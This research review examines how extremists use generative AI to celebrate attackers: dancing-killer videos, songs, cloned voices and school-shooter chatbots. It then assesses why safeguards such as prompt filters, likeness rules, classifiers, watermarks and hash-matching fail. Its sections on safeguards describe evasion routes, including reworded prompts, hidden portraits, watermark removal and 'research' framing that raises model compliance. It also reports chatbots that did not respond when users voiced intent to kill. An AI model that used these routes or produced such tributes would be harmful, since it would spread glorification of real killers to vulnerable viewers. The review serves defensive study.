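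The jihadist images were quite different. Many featured lions, lion cubs and horses, which recall well-known phrases from Islamic State's official propaganda. Makers typically added *nasheeds* (religious chants) or other elements so that followers would understand the intended meaning. Other images showed armed horsemen, pickup trucks and masked fighters, or people at prayer. An image of an anonymous horseman isn't an attacker tribute, though it may glorify fighting, because it doesn't show a real perpetrator.

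The extreme-right and jihadist results suggest that tributes are only part of what extremists make with AI, and perhaps a smaller part among committed jihadists than on the extreme right. Lucini and Graphika could not have found this because both studies focused on content that celebrates killers or other violence. VOX-Pol does not give the proportions, so the difference could be large or modest.

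### Violent cartoon food

The food videos are only marginally relevant because most contain no attacker. They began as a harmless genre in which fruit and vegetables with human features act out romances and betrayals. Pugnana describes a violent offshoot in which the characters mutilate one another with guns, axes and saws, in the bright style of a children's film. Much of it is only gore, but some imitates the methods of drug cartels, and she found "a few posts" that recall terrorist propaganda.

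In one of these, a carrot blows up a potato after an opening that resembles the start of an official Islamic State video. In another, a carrot caliph promises his army that their state will return, adapting a real slogan. Both makers tagged their posts with terms that Islamic State supporters use on TikTok, so the resemblance is unlikely to be accidental. An extreme-right account referred in its profile to Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi terrorist organisation, and No Lives Matter, a group that promotes nihilistic violence. It also posted a parody recruitment image and a flag based on Atomwaffen's.

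Users commented below the videos with the number of people killed by well-known extreme-right attackers, and some posted stickers with accelerationist symbols. Lucini saw the same pattern on TikTok, where commenters explained attacks that the dancing videos did not. But with the food videos, attackers are often mentioned only in the comments. A strict count of attacker tributes would leave out nearly all of these videos and might include some of the comments.

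Pugnana does not think that committed supporters of these groups made the videos. She sees them as imitations of a style, but worries that young viewers could follow the comments into real extremist communities. This is possible, but the study did not track viewers, so it does not show how often it happens. The study gives better evidence that the videos are hard to recognize. Someone who has never seen an Islamic State video would not notice that a cartoon was copying one, and a filter trained on pictures of attackers would not detect it.

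### Do jihadist supporters avoid showing faces?

The studies seem to disagree about whether jihadist AI content shows faces. VOX-Pol reports that Salafi-jihadist AI content largely avoided human faces, which it says Salafi Islam forbids people to depict. Lucini found recognisable attackers throughout the pro-jihadist videos, and Graphika saw the Sri Lankan and Moscow attackers in videos by Islamic State fans. This may be because committed supporters avoid faces, while looser fans, who enjoy the violence but care little about doctrine, do not.

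The best evidence that committed supporters care about faces comes from five AI-made news bulletins described in *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts* (Borgonovo, 2024). The first appeared on 26 March 2024, four days after gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall near Moscow, on a server that Islamic State supporters run with Rocket.Chat, a messaging program. Its maker used one AI tool to create a presenter, another to read a text aloud in Arabic, and a third to match the presenter's lips to the recording. The first video reviewed Islamic State's statements about the attack, and later ones covered the group's operations in the Middle East and Africa.

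The bulletins imitated the style of CNN and the BBC. Nobody had commissioned them, but the maker put his own logo on four of them, as a media outlet would. He illustrated recent operations with pictures from as early as 2017 and cropped out some of the captions that would have shown their dates. Other users liked the bulletins, and one asked for a version in English. Another objected on religious grounds, and after an exchange with him the maker blurred the presenter's face.

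On a server where committed supporters gather, a single objection was enough to get the picture changed. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the presenter was an invented newsreader rather than an attacker, and the maker had published him with his face uncovered before anyone complained. Borgonovo also saw several other users on the server describe their own attempts to make propaganda with AI, and nobody objected. VOX-Pol cites this same article for its statement that Salafi Islam forbids depicting faces, so the two sources are not independent evidence of how supporters apply the rule.

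Makers may have reasons besides religion to leave out a face. Some of the images VOX-Pol describes hide a jihadist leader's portrait inside a picture of something else, and viewers have to work out who it is. Someone who objected to showing any face would be unlikely to hide one for viewers to find. The makers more likely hid the portraits to get past moderation software, and VOX-Pol lists these images among the ways of evading moderation.

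ISD offers the closest thing to a test, because it sorted the makers of jihadist AI content into three groups after following them for six months:

- Purists support Islamic State, al-Qaeda or a similar group, and use AI to get its propaganda into spaces where other communities will see and share it.
- Fans from a subset of the TCC celebrate jihadists who killed Christians. ISD believes they mainly want to taunt victims and avenge attacks on Muslims such as the one in Christchurch, and some of them also venerate killers who were not jihadists.
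- Trolls have no particular loyalty and use terrorist violence to attract attention and demean victims.

These groups make the first half of the explanation plausible. Many people who post admiring videos of jihadist attackers are not committed to the jihadist cause, and they like the same figures and dances that Lucini found. The organiser of the Sri Lanka bombings was the most popular character in ISD's collection, where he appears in a football crowd beside the Christchurch gunman. An article that classifies videos as "pro-Salafi-jihadi" by who appears in them would probably include many videos by fans and trolls. The Christchurch Call report may have placed similar videos in its category for nihilistic violence and "other hybridised threats", which would make the videos left in its Salafi-jihadist category look more devout.

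But the purists showed faces too, so hiding or showing faces doesn't cleanly separate committed supporters from fans. ISD reports that the purists, like the fans and trolls, used Viggle and another tool, PixVerse, to put attackers into dance videos. They also made cartoon versions of official propaganda, including one of Islamic State's late spokesman.

The weaker claim that committed supporters show faces less often than fans do could still be true, but ISD's collection can't test it. Its researchers searched for the names of ideologues and attackers, and they say that every video they labelled as "Slop Jihad" featured at least one of these people. The sample would therefore have missed a committed supporter who posted only lions and horsemen. ISD also doesn't report how many of the 71 accounts belonged to each group.

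Age and discipline probably also explain part of the difference. ISD says some jihadist groups have called using AI an obligation while asking supporters to use it responsibly, and that younger supporters have completely ignored this guidance. A teenager can sincerely support Islamic State and still care more about what is popular on TikTok than about an older supporter's view of images. The platform matters too, because other supporters on the Rocket.Chat server could correct the newsreader's maker, whereas somebody who posts a dancing gunman on TikTok is mostly addressing strangers.

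Looser fans also didn't need AI to start showing attackers' faces. GNET describes Indonesian TikTok edits of two men convicted of the 2002 Bali bombings, in a style that requires no generated images. One edit praises a bomber's youthful good looks, and its caption tells viewers to copy his haircut but not his actions. Like many of the AI videos, it treats a terrorist much as a fan account treats an actor.

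Most likely, both studies are accurate and differ because they covered different mixtures of people. To find out how much commitment matters, researchers would need to collect jihadist AI posts without searching for attackers by name, classify the accounts as ISD did, and record whether each post shows a recognisable face, a disguised one or none. They would also need to separate animated photographs from faces invented by a model, because the objection on the Rocket.Chat server was about an invented face.

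## How are AI songs, voices and chatbots used to celebrate attackers?

Fans have built chatbots that play the part of school shooters, and users have held tens of thousands of conversations with some of them. There are also AI songs that praise attackers, but few published examples. Most of the cloned voices that researchers describe belong to ideologues such as Hitler, not to people who carried out attacks. Most of the research on AI music dates from 2024, when song generators were new, and is older than the research on video.

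### AI songs in 2024

The clearest example of an AI song praising an attacker is in the ADL's *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* (June 2024). ADL researchers found what they called a vast library of disturbing songs made with the song generator Suno, including one that presents the Christchurch gunman as a courageous saviour.

This song is the only attacker tribute among the dozen or so songs the article describes. Most of the others insult Jews, Black people or migrants, joke about the Holocaust, or hint at violence. The ADL gives no play counts and doesn't explain how it searched. Its article therefore shows that someone made such a song and that Suno's lyric filter did not block it. It does not show whether many people made similar songs or whether anyone listened.

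ActiveFence, a company that sells safety tools to AI developers, also surveyed how extremists use AI music. It says people who promote hate, terrorism and misinformation had been quickly adopting AI music tools since March 2024. Its public notice of the survey doesn't give the number of songs, and it groups these users together, so we can't tell whether any songs featured attackers.

Lopes, who studied the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, gives a much better account of how people made the songs. Users there had written thousands of posts about music propaganda since Suno's release. Beginners would post a song and complain about the rhythm, more experienced users would suggest changes to the lyrics or style, and the beginners would try again. Few users wrote their own lyrics, because chatbots were quicker and often better. They also set the same lyrics to rock, country and classical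 music so that listeners could choose a style, then uploaded the songs to larger platforms. One user claimed to have made two albums and published 40 songs.

With the software, users no longer needed a band, but they still wanted other people's opinions of their songs. A fan with no musical ability could get the same help with a tribute to a killer, though Lopes does not describe anyone doing so. Most of the songs in his article are racist or antisemitic. One urges lonely, suicidal listeners to attack crowded places, which is incitement, but as he describes it, the song doesn't celebrate any particular attacker.

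### Does anyone care about machine-made songs?

Pieslak, a professor at the City College of New York who studies the culture of extremist movements, replied to the ADL later in 2024 in *Assessing the Role of GAI Music in the Context of Extremism*. He thought AI music had little influence on these movements.

Stormfront, a long-running white-nationalist forum, had two threads about AI music, with four participants in total. The first was a conversation between two users that lasted a little over two months. The second involved three users, including one from the first thread, and ended in less than a month. On the AI music service Suno, a song praising Hitler had 158 plays.

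Pieslak's argument about authenticity doesn't depend on those numbers. He thought extremist music gets its force from relationships between people. Fans of Skrewdriver, a British neo-Nazi rock band, knew the musicians meant what they sang. A machine-made joke song about Hitler can't carry the same meaning, he argued, however good it sounds. He thought jihadist organisations had even more to lose by using AI. Many of them claim to be building a state, and if followers discovered that an official chant came from an AI generator, they might question the group's resources and sincerity. He had seen no jihadist music or recitation made with AI, and expected any future examples to come from hobbyists with no ties to a group.

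The audience figures are the weakest part of his case. Pieslak says that AI music circulated mainly on 4chan and Telegram and less on Stormfront, so he counted users where he expected few. Lopes found thousands of posts on 4chan. Because users there are anonymous, a few dozen enthusiasts could have written many of them, but that would still be more than four people. The count of 158 plays also excludes any copies on other sites. TikTok, for example, lets users put someone else's audio under a new video, and *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (Geboers and Bösch, 2025) examines how the far right exploits this.

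Jihadist AI music had also appeared before Pieslak wrote, at least on a broad definition. Siegel (2024), in *AI Jihad*, describes TikTok videos in which cloned voices of famous YouTubers and cartoon characters, including SpongeBob SquarePants, sing battle nasheeds. Some had hundreds of thousands of views. The makers probably took existing nasheeds and replaced the singer's voice, so Pieslak could fairly say that nobody had composed new music with AI. But he also said that AI had not been used for recitation, and a war chant in a cloned cartoon voice is hard to exclude from that category. VOX-Pol's version of the Lopes article adds nasheeds to the list of AI songs on 4chan, although on a far-right board these may well have been parodies.

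Siegel attributes the videos to affiliates or sympathisers of al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and does not identify any as an official release. This is roughly what Pieslak predicted. Authenticity hardly matters to viewers of a cartoon sponge singing a war chant, because the joke depends on the voice being fake. The videos glorify fighting and Islamic State in general, though, and Siegel does not describe any that honour a particular attacker.

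The authenticity argument also depends on listeners knowing how a song was made. In October 2025, PolitiFact reported on AI tribute songs to Charlie Kirk, the murdered American conservative activist. Some listeners believed Justin Bieber had recorded one of them. These songs honour a victim, and their listeners were not an extremist movement, so they are only indirect evidence. Still, people who would reject a machine-made tribute may accept one they think a person sang.

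AI songs with far-right themes have also reached far more people than Pieslak's example did. ArtsHub's *How AI music has become a common fixture of far-right hate* describes a song, made with Udio, that used an insulting term for young men from migrant families and entered the German top 50 in August 2024. The youth wing of the far-right party AfD released a dance track with an AI-generated video of deportations. AI Musicpreneur, a music blog, later reported AI-made hate songs in the Dutch viral charts. These cases show that AI music can be popular and that an organisation can use AI to promote a song without apparent embarrassment. But a party that wants votes has different needs from an underground movement. None of these songs praises a killer, either, and people who enjoy a song about deportation might still be disgusted by one about a massacre.

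### The songs fans already had

More recent research on music about attackers mostly describes songs that people seem to have made themselves. Kalender (2026), in *Extremist Music Communities and Online Radicalisation*, listened to 244 songs connected with a 17-year-old who killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Tennessee in January 2025. The attacker had shared nearly all of them on the streaming site SoundCloud. Some of the data come from a copy of his profile that another user apparently created as a shrine, a form of tribute that doesn't require AI.

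Some of the songs are about mass shooters, and others are sung from a shooter's point of view. In the second kind, the singer has to imagine the killer's thoughts and often invents a motive. One song portrays the Sandy Hook shooter as a typical incel, though investigators never confirmed his motive. Kalender also warns that the singers express so much self-hatred that it can be hard to tell praise from condemnation.

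The boy was devoted to the musicians as well as the songs. Ten artists accounted for 46% of the collection. He listed his ten favourites in his diary, bought their T-shirts and photographed himself wearing them. He also wrote that the music had prepared him mentally for murder, although Kalender can't tell how far he was joking. Pieslak thought machine-made music could not produce this kind of attachment. Kalender doesn't discuss AI, and some of the tracks could involve it, but their rough, home-made sound and the boy's loyalty to particular artists suggest that people made most of them.

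A year after the shooting, the median song had 6,984 plays, about 44 times as many as the Suno song Pieslak found. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the songs were on another platform and the shooting had drawn some of the listeners. People were still leaving comments about the boy more than a year later. The 244 songs also reflect one teenager's taste, and he may have disliked AI music more than other fans do.

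A study of Islamic State supporters in Indonesia also fits Pieslak's view. Ismail (2026), in *Extremist Nasheeds*, followed a Facebook community that released more than 70 videos of translated nasheeds between August 2024 and October 2025. The nasheeds mostly glorify fighters and martyrs in general, and many of the videos passed 1,000 views. The administrator used AI to make background landscapes, but Ismail doesn't report any AI singing. Members requested nasheeds and suggested changes to the pictures, and the administrator often complied. This contact with other supporters seems to have been much of the appeal.

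*Time to Stop the Music* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank in Washington, reports the largest audiences. Its researchers found more than 550 songs on SoundCloud that they judged to break the site's rules on extremist content, most of them connected with Hamas. The most popular song it describes had more than 2.3 million listens. The song's cover shows the silhouette of a former Hamas military commander, and its lyrics celebrate the attacks of 7 October 2023. Another song, which recounts details of the attacks, had over 303,000 listens. A song honouring a bomb-maker whom Israel killed in 1996 had only about 5,000 after ten years on the site.

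The memo supports treating some of these songs, but not all, as hand-made and comparing them with the AI ones. The researchers traced songs to three bands, including one that ten Palestinians and seven Lebanese founded in 1992. Other recordings were on SoundCloud about ten years ago, before anyone could generate a song from a prompt. The only AI-generated content FDD mentions is cover art, such as a picture of a paraglider flying into Jerusalem.

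But the memo's researchers did not check each recording for AI, and the memo does not link the song with 2.3 million listens to any band. That song celebrates an attack from late 2023, so its maker could have had access to an AI generator. Most of the collection is probably not AI-made, but only the songs by known bands and the older uploads can safely be treated as human-made for comparison. The researchers also analysed the audio of only 30 songs and relied on titles, artwork, descriptions and comments for the rest. All 30 glorified terrorism, but many songs in the wider collection may praise Hamas without honouring a particular attacker.

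### Cloned voices

A cloned voice lets a dead or imprisoned person appear to speak again. The most widely heard examples are English versions of Hitler's speeches. GNET reports that neo-Nazi networks have made them with commercial cloning services since January 2024. They use clips, usually under 30 seconds long, and add popular music and a soft silhouette. According to ISD figures that GNET cites, such videos had more than 50 million views by September 2024.

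These videos try to restore a dictator's reputation rather than praise someone for a terrorist attack, so they are related to attacker tributes but aren't examples of them. Some of their views also came from people laughing at Hitler. Media Matters found a TikTok video with 2.4 million views in which a user mimed to one of the speeches as a toilet joke. A video with the same audio that attracted admiring comments had about 270,000 views.

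An audiobook released in November 2025 is more closely tied to saints culture. The Counter Extremism Project found a recording of *Siege*, the collected newsletters in which James Mason praised racist murderers, read in an AI-generated version of Mason's voice. According to The Guardian's *Extremists are using AI voice cloning to supercharge propaganda* (2025), an analyst at the project said that several neo-Nazi groups require their members to read the book, and that the audiobook's creator had already released similar AI content. Even with AI, the audiobook took work, and Inside Telecom's *Cloned Voices Fuel a New Wave of Digital Extremism* quotes someone who had been working on it for several months.

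Supporters also turn attackers' own writing into audio. On Telegram, the Counter Extremism Project found a reading of the manifesto left by a racist gunman who attacked a shop in Jacksonville, Florida. The narrator calls the gunman a saint and encourages others to follow his example. The recording is clearly a tribute, but the project doesn't describe the voice as AI-generated, and a person could have read the text.

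The closest equivalent to the dancing videos would be an attacker's cloned voice reading his own manifesto. This is possible for any killer who left a usable recording, but neither the *Siege* audiobook nor the Jacksonville reading is an example. Such a clone would also add more to what fans already have than a cloned speech by a famous leader does. ISD found TikTok users setting their videos to genuine speeches by Osama bin Laden and several Islamic State leaders. Those men left plenty of audio, so cloning is useful mainly for translating it or inventing new statements. Many school shooters left very little, so a fan who wants to hear one speak at length has to fabricate the speech.

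### Chatbots modelled on mass shooters

Character.AI, a service popular with teenagers, lets users create characters and chat with them. Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024) showed that many of these characters were modelled on real killers. The reporters opened an account as a 14-year-old and could use every school-shooter bot they found. The homepage also began to recommend some, including one based on a Columbine attacker that had logged more than 157,400 chats.

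Most of the bots resemble True Crime Community fan fiction, with the killers as brothers, best friends or boyfriends. One version of the Sandy Hook shooter plays a dancing game in an arcade, and another casts the user as his babysitter. The creator of these bots had made more than 20 characters, nearly all young murderers, and described their purpose as educational and historical. The most popular Sandy Hook version had over 27,000 chats.

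Chat counts like these are easy to misread because one devoted user can start many conversations. The creator's profile also displayed a total of 244,500 chats. Futurism took this to mean conversations the creator had personally held, while Gizmodo reported that the creator's bots had held more than 200,000. The total could therefore reflect either one person's obsession or the bots' audience.

Other users had made bots of murdered children, with their full names and photographs. A bot of a six-year-old victim had nearly 16,000 chats. In some of these the child is a ghost or an angel, and in others the user becomes the child's friend, parent or teacher. There were also simulations of real school shootings that put the user in the building. Both kinds turn an attacker's crime into a setting for play, much as the Roblox re-creations do, though neither is by itself a tribute to him.

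A chatbot can also promote a cause. According to GNET, Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, talked to several bots that imitated militants, including one that claimed to be a senior leader of Islamic State and tried to recruit him. The school-shooter bots mostly offer companionship instead, which suits a fandom whose members care little about an attacker's politics.

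### A tribute that answers back

The maker of a chatbot that imitates an attacker supplies only the starting point, and each user's messages then help shape the character, whereas a posted picture is the same for everyone who sees it. A user who asks the killer for comfort will probably get a gentle version of him, and one who wants him to boast may get that unless a filter blocks it.

Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, compares this with a mirror. Unlike a film or a song, a chatbot adapts to the user, tends to agree, and in newer systems can remember earlier conversations. Allen sees the killer bots as a new form of an old fascination, and recalls the women who wrote affectionate letters to the serial killer Ted Bundy. A prisoner might not answer a letter, or might answer unpleasantly, but a bot nearly always replies, and its creator can set it up to be kind.

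A chatbot can also put the user in the story as the person a school shooter loves, whereas an AI video can show him falling in love with another killer. Some of the Columbine bots that Futurism found went further and offered support with depression or anxiety, though nothing the real attackers did justifies portraying them as caring. Such bots present the attackers as lovable more directly than a flattering portrait can, because the user experiences the kindness firsthand.

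When Futurism's reporters told the bots that they wanted to kill their classmates, the service did not intervene. Peter Langman, a psychologist who studies school shootings, told them that someone already considering violence might take an indifferent reply as tacit permission. Chatbots differ in this way from posters, which nobody expects to object. Langman did not think a chatbot would cause an attack, and Allen likewise sees no general path from these chats to violence.

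These conversations are much harder for monitors to judge than videos. Comments under a video give some indication of how viewers took it, but with a bot, monitors can read only the public description and chat count, not what other people say to it. Some users will be admirers, while others are curious, want to shout at a murderer, or are trying to make the bot say something absurd. The page of a bot with 27,000 chats would look much the same whether users had praised it or insulted it.

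### What Character.AI did

Character.AI's terms already prohibited excessively violent content and the promotion of terrorism when Futurism contacted the company in December 2024. Its reporters pointed out three of one creator's five Sandy Hook bots. Character.AI removed those three but left the other two online and did not suspend the creator.

Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025) reported the following month that the company had removed the chatbots, but Futurism found in February that it had removed only those Futurism's reporters had flagged. In the meantime, Character.AI had sent the supposed 14-year-old a promotional email inviting them into a role-play at the Belgrade school where a pupil murdered nine students and a guard in 2023. The bot, which had hundreds of thousands of chats, listed the killer and the dead girls by their first names as classmates.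 The company was now promoting what its users made, when previously it could be accused only of failing to notice it. Character.AI took the bot down after Futurism contacted it, but again left the creator's similar bots in place.

In March 2025, after a different controversy over bots that imitated a dead teenager, the company told Fortune (2025) that users were creating hundreds of thousands of characters a day and that it was adding names to a blocklist to stop them from making certain characters. Staff can't inspect every new bot at that volume, but that doesn't explain why the blocklist lacked the full names of the most notorious school shooters in America.

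That October, Character.AI announced a change that Fortune described as a ban on users under 18 and Futurism described more narrowly as a limit on minors' long conversations with bots. By either account, the change restricted who could chat, not which characters were available.

Bots of killers were still on the platform in March 2026. Futurism found bots of at least eleven attackers through a simple keyword search, many with real names and photographs, and one account had 24 bots of mass killers and serial killers. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found several more during a separate investigation into whether chatbots help people plan attacks. One used the Uvalde school shooter's mirror selfie. The company behind the platform replied that it has prominent disclaimers and that conversations with its characters are fictional, according to The Verge Today's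 *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*. A disclaimer may help users who think a bot is a real person, but it does little about fans who already know the bot is fictional and like it.

Some of the bots Futurism found in 2026 had thousands of interactions, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands in 2024. The restrictions on minors may have reduced their use, or these may have been newer bots that replaced deleted ones and had less time to accumulate chats. The reporters did not track the same characters over time, so their figures can't explain the difference. It is also unclear whether Character.AI has removed the bots since March.

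## Which safeguards failed, and what would strengthen them?

AI tools and social platforms can check for forbidden content at about ten points between a user's request and a published post, and tributes to attackers have got past most of these checks. The filters mainly look for names, gore and slogans, but a tribute's meaning depends on who the person is and what viewers already know about him. A video of a young man dancing outside a supermarket looks harmless to any person or software that recognises neither the man nor the supermarket.

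### Requests, names and faces

The first safeguard is the model's own refusal to produce a tribute. In many products, a language model screens the user's request before it reaches an image generator, and can block it. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's risks, safeguards and test results, describes such a step. Unlike a list of banned words, a language model can consider the whole request and guess its purpose, but it has to rely mostly on what the user tells it.

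*Guardrails Under Test* reports the first run of a Tech Against Terrorism benchmark that put harmful requests to 27 language models and varied the reason the user gave. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. People making tributes can probably exploit the same weakness, because someone who asks for a funny video of a boy in a school corridor gives the model no reason to refuse. The percentages themselves don't apply to tributes, since the benchmark tested requests for help with terrorist activity.

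*Artificial Intelligence* (Saltman and Gilmour, 2025), a policy brief by two GIFCT staff members, describes a filter that evaluates a prompt before the model receives it and can rewrite the prompt to make it safer. The simplest version is a list of forbidden names. It stops a careless request for a notorious killer, but somebody has to update it after every attack, and some attackers share their names with thousands of other people. A list also misses prompts that don't name the killer, and Graphika found that users had made recognisable depictions of killers with Sora this way.

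Saltman and Gilmour also describe contextual guardrails, which consider a user's earlier prompts and could catch someone who keeps rewording a refused request. They are less useful against a user who starts with wording that has already worked for someone else. Graphika saw makers exchange advice on such wording in the comments under AI videos and in TikTok tutorials.

A likeness rule restricts the generation of recognisable real people. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the tool would not generate public figures from a text prompt at launch, and it blocked videos of any real person who had not opted in. This is potentially the strongest safeguard against lifelike tributes, because it should exclude any attacker who hasn't consented, without anyone having to decide whether the video praises him.

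The software still has to recognise the killer, which is much harder for a teenager who appeared in three news photographs than for a film star. Developers also wrote their rules on depicting real people mainly to prevent impersonation and abuse. When a real person did appear in a Sora 2 video, OpenAI applied extra checks for nudity, graphic violence and certain kinds of fraud, all of which a flattering video of a murderer would pass.

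Image-to-video tools start from a picture, so their safeguards depend on checking what users upload, but an attacker's school photograph looks like any other. At launch, Sora 2 restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person and accepted no video uploads, yet Graphika saw tribute makers get attackers' faces past the upload check. OpenAI had warned that its safeguards might change, so some makers may have faced looser rules than the ones it announced.

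A tool could compare uploads with a reference set of attackers' faces. The set might not need to be large, since the Terrorgram network's 2022 film honoured 105 killers and the most popular subjects recur constantly. But the tool would have to run facial recognition on every user's pictures to find a tiny number of tributes, and it would sometimes block an innocent lookalike or a documentary maker. GIFCT (2025), in a working-group report on AI, notes that developers who prioritise users' privacy may be less able to monitor misuse.

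### Checks on the finished work

After generating a video, a tool can run it through a classifier, a model that scores content for a forbidden category and blocks or flags matches. Sora 2's classifiers checked the frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the audio. OpenAI also used a model trained to reason about its content policies, which should be better than a gore detector at detecting when a cheerful scene re-enacts a massacre. The model would still need information about the massacre, which it is least likely to have if the massacre is recent. Many tributes also contain no blood or weapons that would trigger closer review.

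Lyric filters have the same problem. They check for slurs, threats and forbidden names, but a ballad about a brave man who saves his people can use the same words whether he is a firefighter or a gunman. The Suno song that ADL found about the Christchurch gunman passed this kind of filter.

Some makers probably broke none of the image tool's rules, because they added the incriminating parts, such as a religious chant or a death toll, afterwards. If an Islamic State supporter generates a lion, for example, the tool can't detect the chant that will later accompany it. VOX-Pol says technology companies find such content harder to detect because the underlying scenes are ordinary.

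Developers and platforms each have only part of the evidence. The developer can see the prompt, the uploaded picture and any failed attempts, but not the caption or death toll that the user adds in an editing app. The platform can see the finished post and the comments, but usually not the prompt.

### Watermarks and the tool's own feed

Watermarks and provenance labels record how someone made a file. Sora put a visible moving watermark on downloaded videos and embedded C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin. OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that it also had internal search tools that could trace a video to Sora with high accuracy. ChatGPT Images 2.5 adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind.

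People can remove some of these marks. EnterpriseAM, a business news site, cites 404 Media's finding that half a dozen websites were already offering to remove Sora's visible watermark, and that all the services the reporters tested did so within seconds. A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a video is real or that another tool made it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) reported that five of the racist AI videos it examined on TikTok appeared to carry the watermark of Google's Veo, but in most cases its reporters couldn't tell which tool the maker had used.

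Even an intact watermark doesn't stop a tribute, because it identifies only the tool used to make it. Fans who post videos of dancing killers with Viggle's watermark in the corner evidently don't mind people knowing that the videos are AI-generated. Provenance is more useful to investigators. OpenAI could perhaps find the account that made a Sora tribute posted on TikTok, but only if TikTok noticed the video and sent it to OpenAI.

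Some tools also have a feed where users publish their work. In a statement quoted in The Algemeiner's *Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI’s New Sora 2 App*, OpenAI said automated systems scanned everything in Sora's feed, while human reviewers focused on the most serious harms. Those reviewers are therefore unlikely to prioritize a video of a killer playing with a kitten.

Outside tests were less reassuring. *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, a report by Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses, describes what happened when its researchers opened accounts as teenagers. They generated videos of school shootings with a few clicks, and the feed recommended violent and antisemitic material to them. Ekō doesn't say that these videos honoured real attackers, so its findings show failures to block violent content, but not necessarily tributes.

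Feed moderators could, with little effort, search their own service for attackers' names, the way Lucini searched Viggle. This would miss posts that don't name the attacker, but it would find the ones that other fans can locate most easily. It would not affect videos that makers download and publish elsewhere.

### How hash-matching works

Once a tribute reaches a social platform, hash-matching may catch it by comparing its digital fingerprint, or hash, with a shared list of fingerprints of known content. GIFCT runs such a list for its member companies.

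As a simplified example, imagine software that shrinks a picture to sixteen grey squares. It writes 1 for every square lighter than the average and 0 for every darker one, which gives a fingerprint of sixteen bits. The fingerprints below are invented:

| Picture | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the known picture |
|---|---|---|
| Known still from an attack video | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
| The same still, re-encoded at lower quality | 1011 0010 1110 0111 | 1 |
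| Newly generated picture of the attacker | 0010 1011 0100 1100 | 8 |

Suppose the platform accepts a difference of up to two bits as a match. It catches the re-encoded copy, which differs by only one bit because lowering the quality pushed one square across the average. The new picture differs by eight bits, so the platform misses it. We would expect that difference between two unrelated pictures, since each bit has an even chance of agreeing. Accepting up to eight differences would catch the new picture, but it would also match about 60% of unrelated pictures. Real systems use longer fingerprints, which reduce accidental matches but still can't recognise a new picture.

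Edited footage falls between a copy and a new picture. Saltman and Gilmour mention a version of the Christchurch livestream altered with AI to avoid detection and make the killing look like a game. Whether a platform catches such a video depends on how much of the picture has changed and how close a match the platform requires.

Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) reported concern that AI would help terrorist groups get around hash-sharing. Nearly three years later, Heath's *Closing the Gap* (2026) still described GIFCT's hash-sharing database as vulnerable to synthetic media. It added that the database records individual pieces of content rather than patterns of misuse that might reveal how people get AI models to produce such content.

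Hash-matching can still limit the spread of a popular tribute. After a moderator identifies an AI video and someone adds its fingerprint to the list, member platforms can find later copies. This works only if the companies agree that the video belongs on the list, and the maker can always generate another.

### What platform classifiers miss

Platforms also use classifiers to find content that nobody has seen before. Saltman and Gilmour's examples of moderation software include logo recognition, text classification and tools that detect banned users returning under other accounts. Logo recognition won't detect a tribute that contains no logo, such as a video of a killer baking a cake. Detecting returning users helps only after a platform has banned them.

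Commenters often supply the meaning that a video leaves out, so a classifier that scored the comments along with the video would have a better chance of recognising a tribute. It would also flag videos whose viewers were condemning the attacker, so a person would need to check the results.

VOX-Pol argues that much AI-generated extremist content falls below the thresholds platforms use, which tend to focus on obvious names and slogans or on a narrow set of harms such as weapons, attack planning and direct incitement. Fosse 107's *How violent extremists are thriving online* reports that Judy Korn, who runs the Violence Prevention Network, told a TikTok safety forum that nihilistic extremism is harder to catch because it doesn't trigger traditional content filters. Her observation covers a whole type of extremism, and no one has published a comparable measurement for tributes.

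### What ADL's test found

ADL reported the best-known outside test of video generators in *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*. Between 11 August and 6 October 2025, its analysts gave the same 50 text prompts to four tools. The prompts, some blatant and others using coded references, covered antisemitic tropes, conspiracy theories, extremist groups and mass shooters.

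| Tool | Prompts refused | Prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 30 | 20 (40%) |
| Veo 3 (Google) | 10 | 40 (80%) |
| Character-3 (Hedra) | 2 | 48 (96%) |
| Sora 1 (OpenAI) | 0 | 50 (100%) |

ADL (2025) said in its press release that the tools produced videos "at least 40 percent of the time". That figure is the result for the best tool, not the average. Across all 200 attempts, the tools refused 42 times and went ahead 79% of the time.

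Only a few of ADL's published examples resemble tributes to attackers. All four tools made a cartoon celebrating two school attackers whom fans often treat as a couple. Sora 2 refused a prompt that alluded to the Christchurch attack, while the other three accepted it. Sora 1 and Hedra accepted a prompt that linked the TCC with a school shooting, but Veo 3 and Sora 2 refused it. ADL doesn't say how many of the 50 prompts concerned attackers, so we can't calculate a separate failure rate for tributes.

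ADL asked for a cartoon of a child showing affection for the 764 network. All four tools complied, and Sora 2 added unrequested dialogue in which the child called 764 a lucky number. The model had apparently missed the context and treated the network's name as an ordinary number.

Sora 2's score may also overstate how well its safeguards work. ADL had tested the original Sora earlier in 2025 and shared some of its prompts with OpenAI, and the new version refused several of these. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on them, but refusing prompts OpenAI had already received doesn't show that Sora 2 would do as well with new ones. ADL also didn't report any harmless prompts for comparison, so a useless tool that refused everything would have scored 50 out of 50.

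### What developers measure

OpenAI's own test of Sora 2 found a much lower failure rate than ADL's. According to the system card, the safeguards blocked 96.82% of unsafe videos in the "Extremism/Hate" category and let through 99.11% of harmless ones. About 3% of the unsafe videos would therefore have reached users, whereas the tool accepted 40% of ADL's prompts.

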